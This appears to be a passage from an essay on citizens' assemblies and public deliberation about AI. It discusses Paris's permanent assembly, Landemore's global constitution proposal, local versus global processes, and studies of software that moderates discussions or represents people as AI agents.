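A firm commitment made before the discussion would help. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues) describes how Paris does this. In 2021 the city council wrote a permanent citizens' assembly into its own rules. The assembly later produced 43 ideas on homelessness, and its members then met politicians and civil servants three times to turn them into a bill with 20 measures. The council passed the bill in July 2024 and promised to review progress after a year. A company could copy the working meetings quite easily by having participants meet the engineers who would have to build what they ask for. Giving the assembly a lasting formal role is harder, because a company can usually rewrite its own rules.

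Governments could impose the commitment instead. Two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees suggested copying the American approval process for medical devices, which requires companies to involve patients. Another expected companies to look for ways around such a rule. An organisation can also meet a legal duty to listen while doing very little, as the three-minute hearing shows.

### A global assembly or many local ones

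Some choices about AI cannot be made locally. If a company decides that its chatbot will remember conversations by default, the decision affects users in both Lagos and Lima, and no city council can change it for everyone. Landemore therefore wants a global process, starting with the companies' own chatbots. At least three of these chatbots reach around a billion people a month, and no government has two-way contact with that many people.

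In the first stage, the chatbots would ask people what AI should and should never do, and other AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. Next, groups would discuss the draft online with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global citizens' assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft. No court would enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but campaigners can still cite against them.

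Landemore acknowledges serious problems. The respondents would be users of certain products, not a cross-section of humanity. The models that combined their answers might also distort them, since a comparison by *The Economist* found that the values AI models express are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because women could demand the vote from a legislature with the power to grant it, while people left out of a chatbot survey would have no such body to turn to until the final stage.

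A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang called for an assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Its narrower purpose would be to help rivals jointly slow the development of the most powerful AI. Landemore and Tang argue that each company and country would prefer a shared slowdown to a race but keeps racing because it does not trust the others to stop. They want independent checks and a witness that every side finds credible, which an assembly meeting on a company's platform could hardly be.

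The size of the world's population also limits how well a global assembly can represent people. If organisers drew 1,000 members from the world's 8 billion people by a simple lottery, a country of 4 million would have a 61 per cent chance of having no member. Organisers could reserve places for small countries, but those few members would still have to speak for millions.

The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants to link local and international deliberation. Communities would hold assemblies on the AI decisions that affect them, and citizens' deliberation would become part of international talks. In September 2026 the campaign was still designing a toolkit for the community assemblies, so there is little to judge yet.

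The alternative is to focus on particular uses. Groves and colleagues concluded that participation works only when people can see what a system is for. One interviewee recalled a project in which members of the public discussed the benefits and harms of AI in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company saw no use for the results. Staff who worked on specific products got much clearer answers. A general chatbot has no obvious set of stakeholders, but it does when it is used to answer questions about housing benefit in one county. A mediator can find the claimants, the caseworkers and the advice charities, and the county can refuse to renew the contract.

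This would suit most of the systems that Gosciak and colleagues discuss, such as loans and school places, even when a large company supplies the software. But it leaves out decisions that only the supplier can make. Snohomish County, which New America describes as the largest American jurisdiction to have held such an assembly, has fewer than one resident for every thousand monthly users of a leading chatbot. The county can decide whether its emergency call centre uses a program, but probably not what data the program was trained on.

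Local groups could have more influence over suppliers if they made the same demand. A supplier can easily ignore one county that asks for a program's error rates, but has a commercial reason to publish them if fifty counties refuse to buy without them. A state can go further and bind every company that operates there. In October 2025 Stanford held a deliberative poll with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado on proposals in Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). Deliberation about such a law can affect companies that would never convene a forum themselves. Somebody else still sets the worldwide defaults, so there is also a case for a global process limited to questions that nobody can settle locally.

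### Software that runs the discussion

A billion people in groups of ten would make 100 million groups. Reading one sentence from each group, at five seconds a sentence, would take one person almost 16 years. Deliberation on this scale therefore depends on software to run the discussions, summarise them, or both.

The platform that Stanford uses for Meta's forums moderates discussions without a human. It manages the queue of speakers, moves the group through the agenda and privately encourages quiet people to speak, sometimes by suggesting an argument that the group has hardly discussed. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), who helped to build it, report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. They also report trials by other researchers. In Finland, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person or by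 video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal, where the platform used only sound, had mostly similar results.

This is good evidence that software can run a deliberative poll. Software may even handle unequal speaking time better than a busy chairperson, because a private prompt does not embarrass anyone. But a similar change of opinion does not show a similar growth of trust. Gelauff and colleagues admit that they could not reproduce online the friendships that people form over coffee and shared meals. Their software is also neutral by design, and participants do not have to reach agreement. The riders and hikers in California did, and Lisa Beutler had to work through years of anger to get them there, which is a much bigger job than prompting a quiet participant to speak.

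Other software, such as Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", writes the agreement. It collects people's written opinions, drafts statements that the group might accept and revises them after criticism. According to a summary in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Such a program could save a real group hours of drafting, but participants write to the program and never have to answer one another. Two neighbours could accept the same statement about a new shelter without one learning that the other still resents a promise the city broke ten years ago.

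AI can also help people prepare for group deliberation. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested a program that guided people's thinking about policies such as facial recognition before they joined a group. About 30 per cent of those who used it changed their level of agreement with a policy, compared with 23 per cent of those who used a static version and 17 per cent of a control group. By the end of the process, average opinion had moved by about the same amount in all three groups. The paper takes this as a sign that the AI did not steer anyone, though the average might not change if the AI had pushed people in opposite directions.

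### Software that speaks for people

Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, went further and built agents that attend the discussion on a person's behalf. An agent interviews the person and then argues with other agents over how to divide a budget among four priorities for AI safety. The researchers measured each person's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one the person wanted:

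similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

Suppose someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each priority. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

In almost 6,000 discussions that AI agents held on behalf of invented people, agents had more influence if they spoke later or if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. Sanders worried that people with more practice at argument would dominate a meeting. With agents, the advantage could go to whoever writes the best instructions or pays for the best model.

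The researchers then asked 746 real people to try three methods. In one, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget. In another, an agent represented them. In the third, they joined the discussion themselves. Most people liked taking part themselves best, and they changed their views more when they did. The agents came second, closing 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion.

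The direct discussion was mostly artificial, because each person talked to four AI agents playing invented characters. The experiment therefore can't show how people would compare an agent with a conversation among humans, who might be angrier, more persuasive or both. An earlier trial suggests the difference could be large. When the agents had to write a policy in words instead of dividing a budget, all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed, unlike people in disputes that need a mediator.

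Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people say, not to replace people. They point out that agents could attend many more discussions than a person has time for, and could consider private information that a company can't share with the public. An agent might help a tenant by reading 200 pages of proposed rules and reporting which ones to worry about. The tenant and landlord would still need to meet to learn anything about each other.

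Some researchers have tried simulating deliberation without human participants. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Koreans considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 AI agents from participants' survey records, gave them summaries of the arguments and had them debate in groups of six. The agents did not reproduce the real panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. Debating did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than reasoning alone did. Better models may narrow the gap, but the people being simulated would still learn nothing from the debate, and accurately predicting their views would not mean they had agreed to anything.
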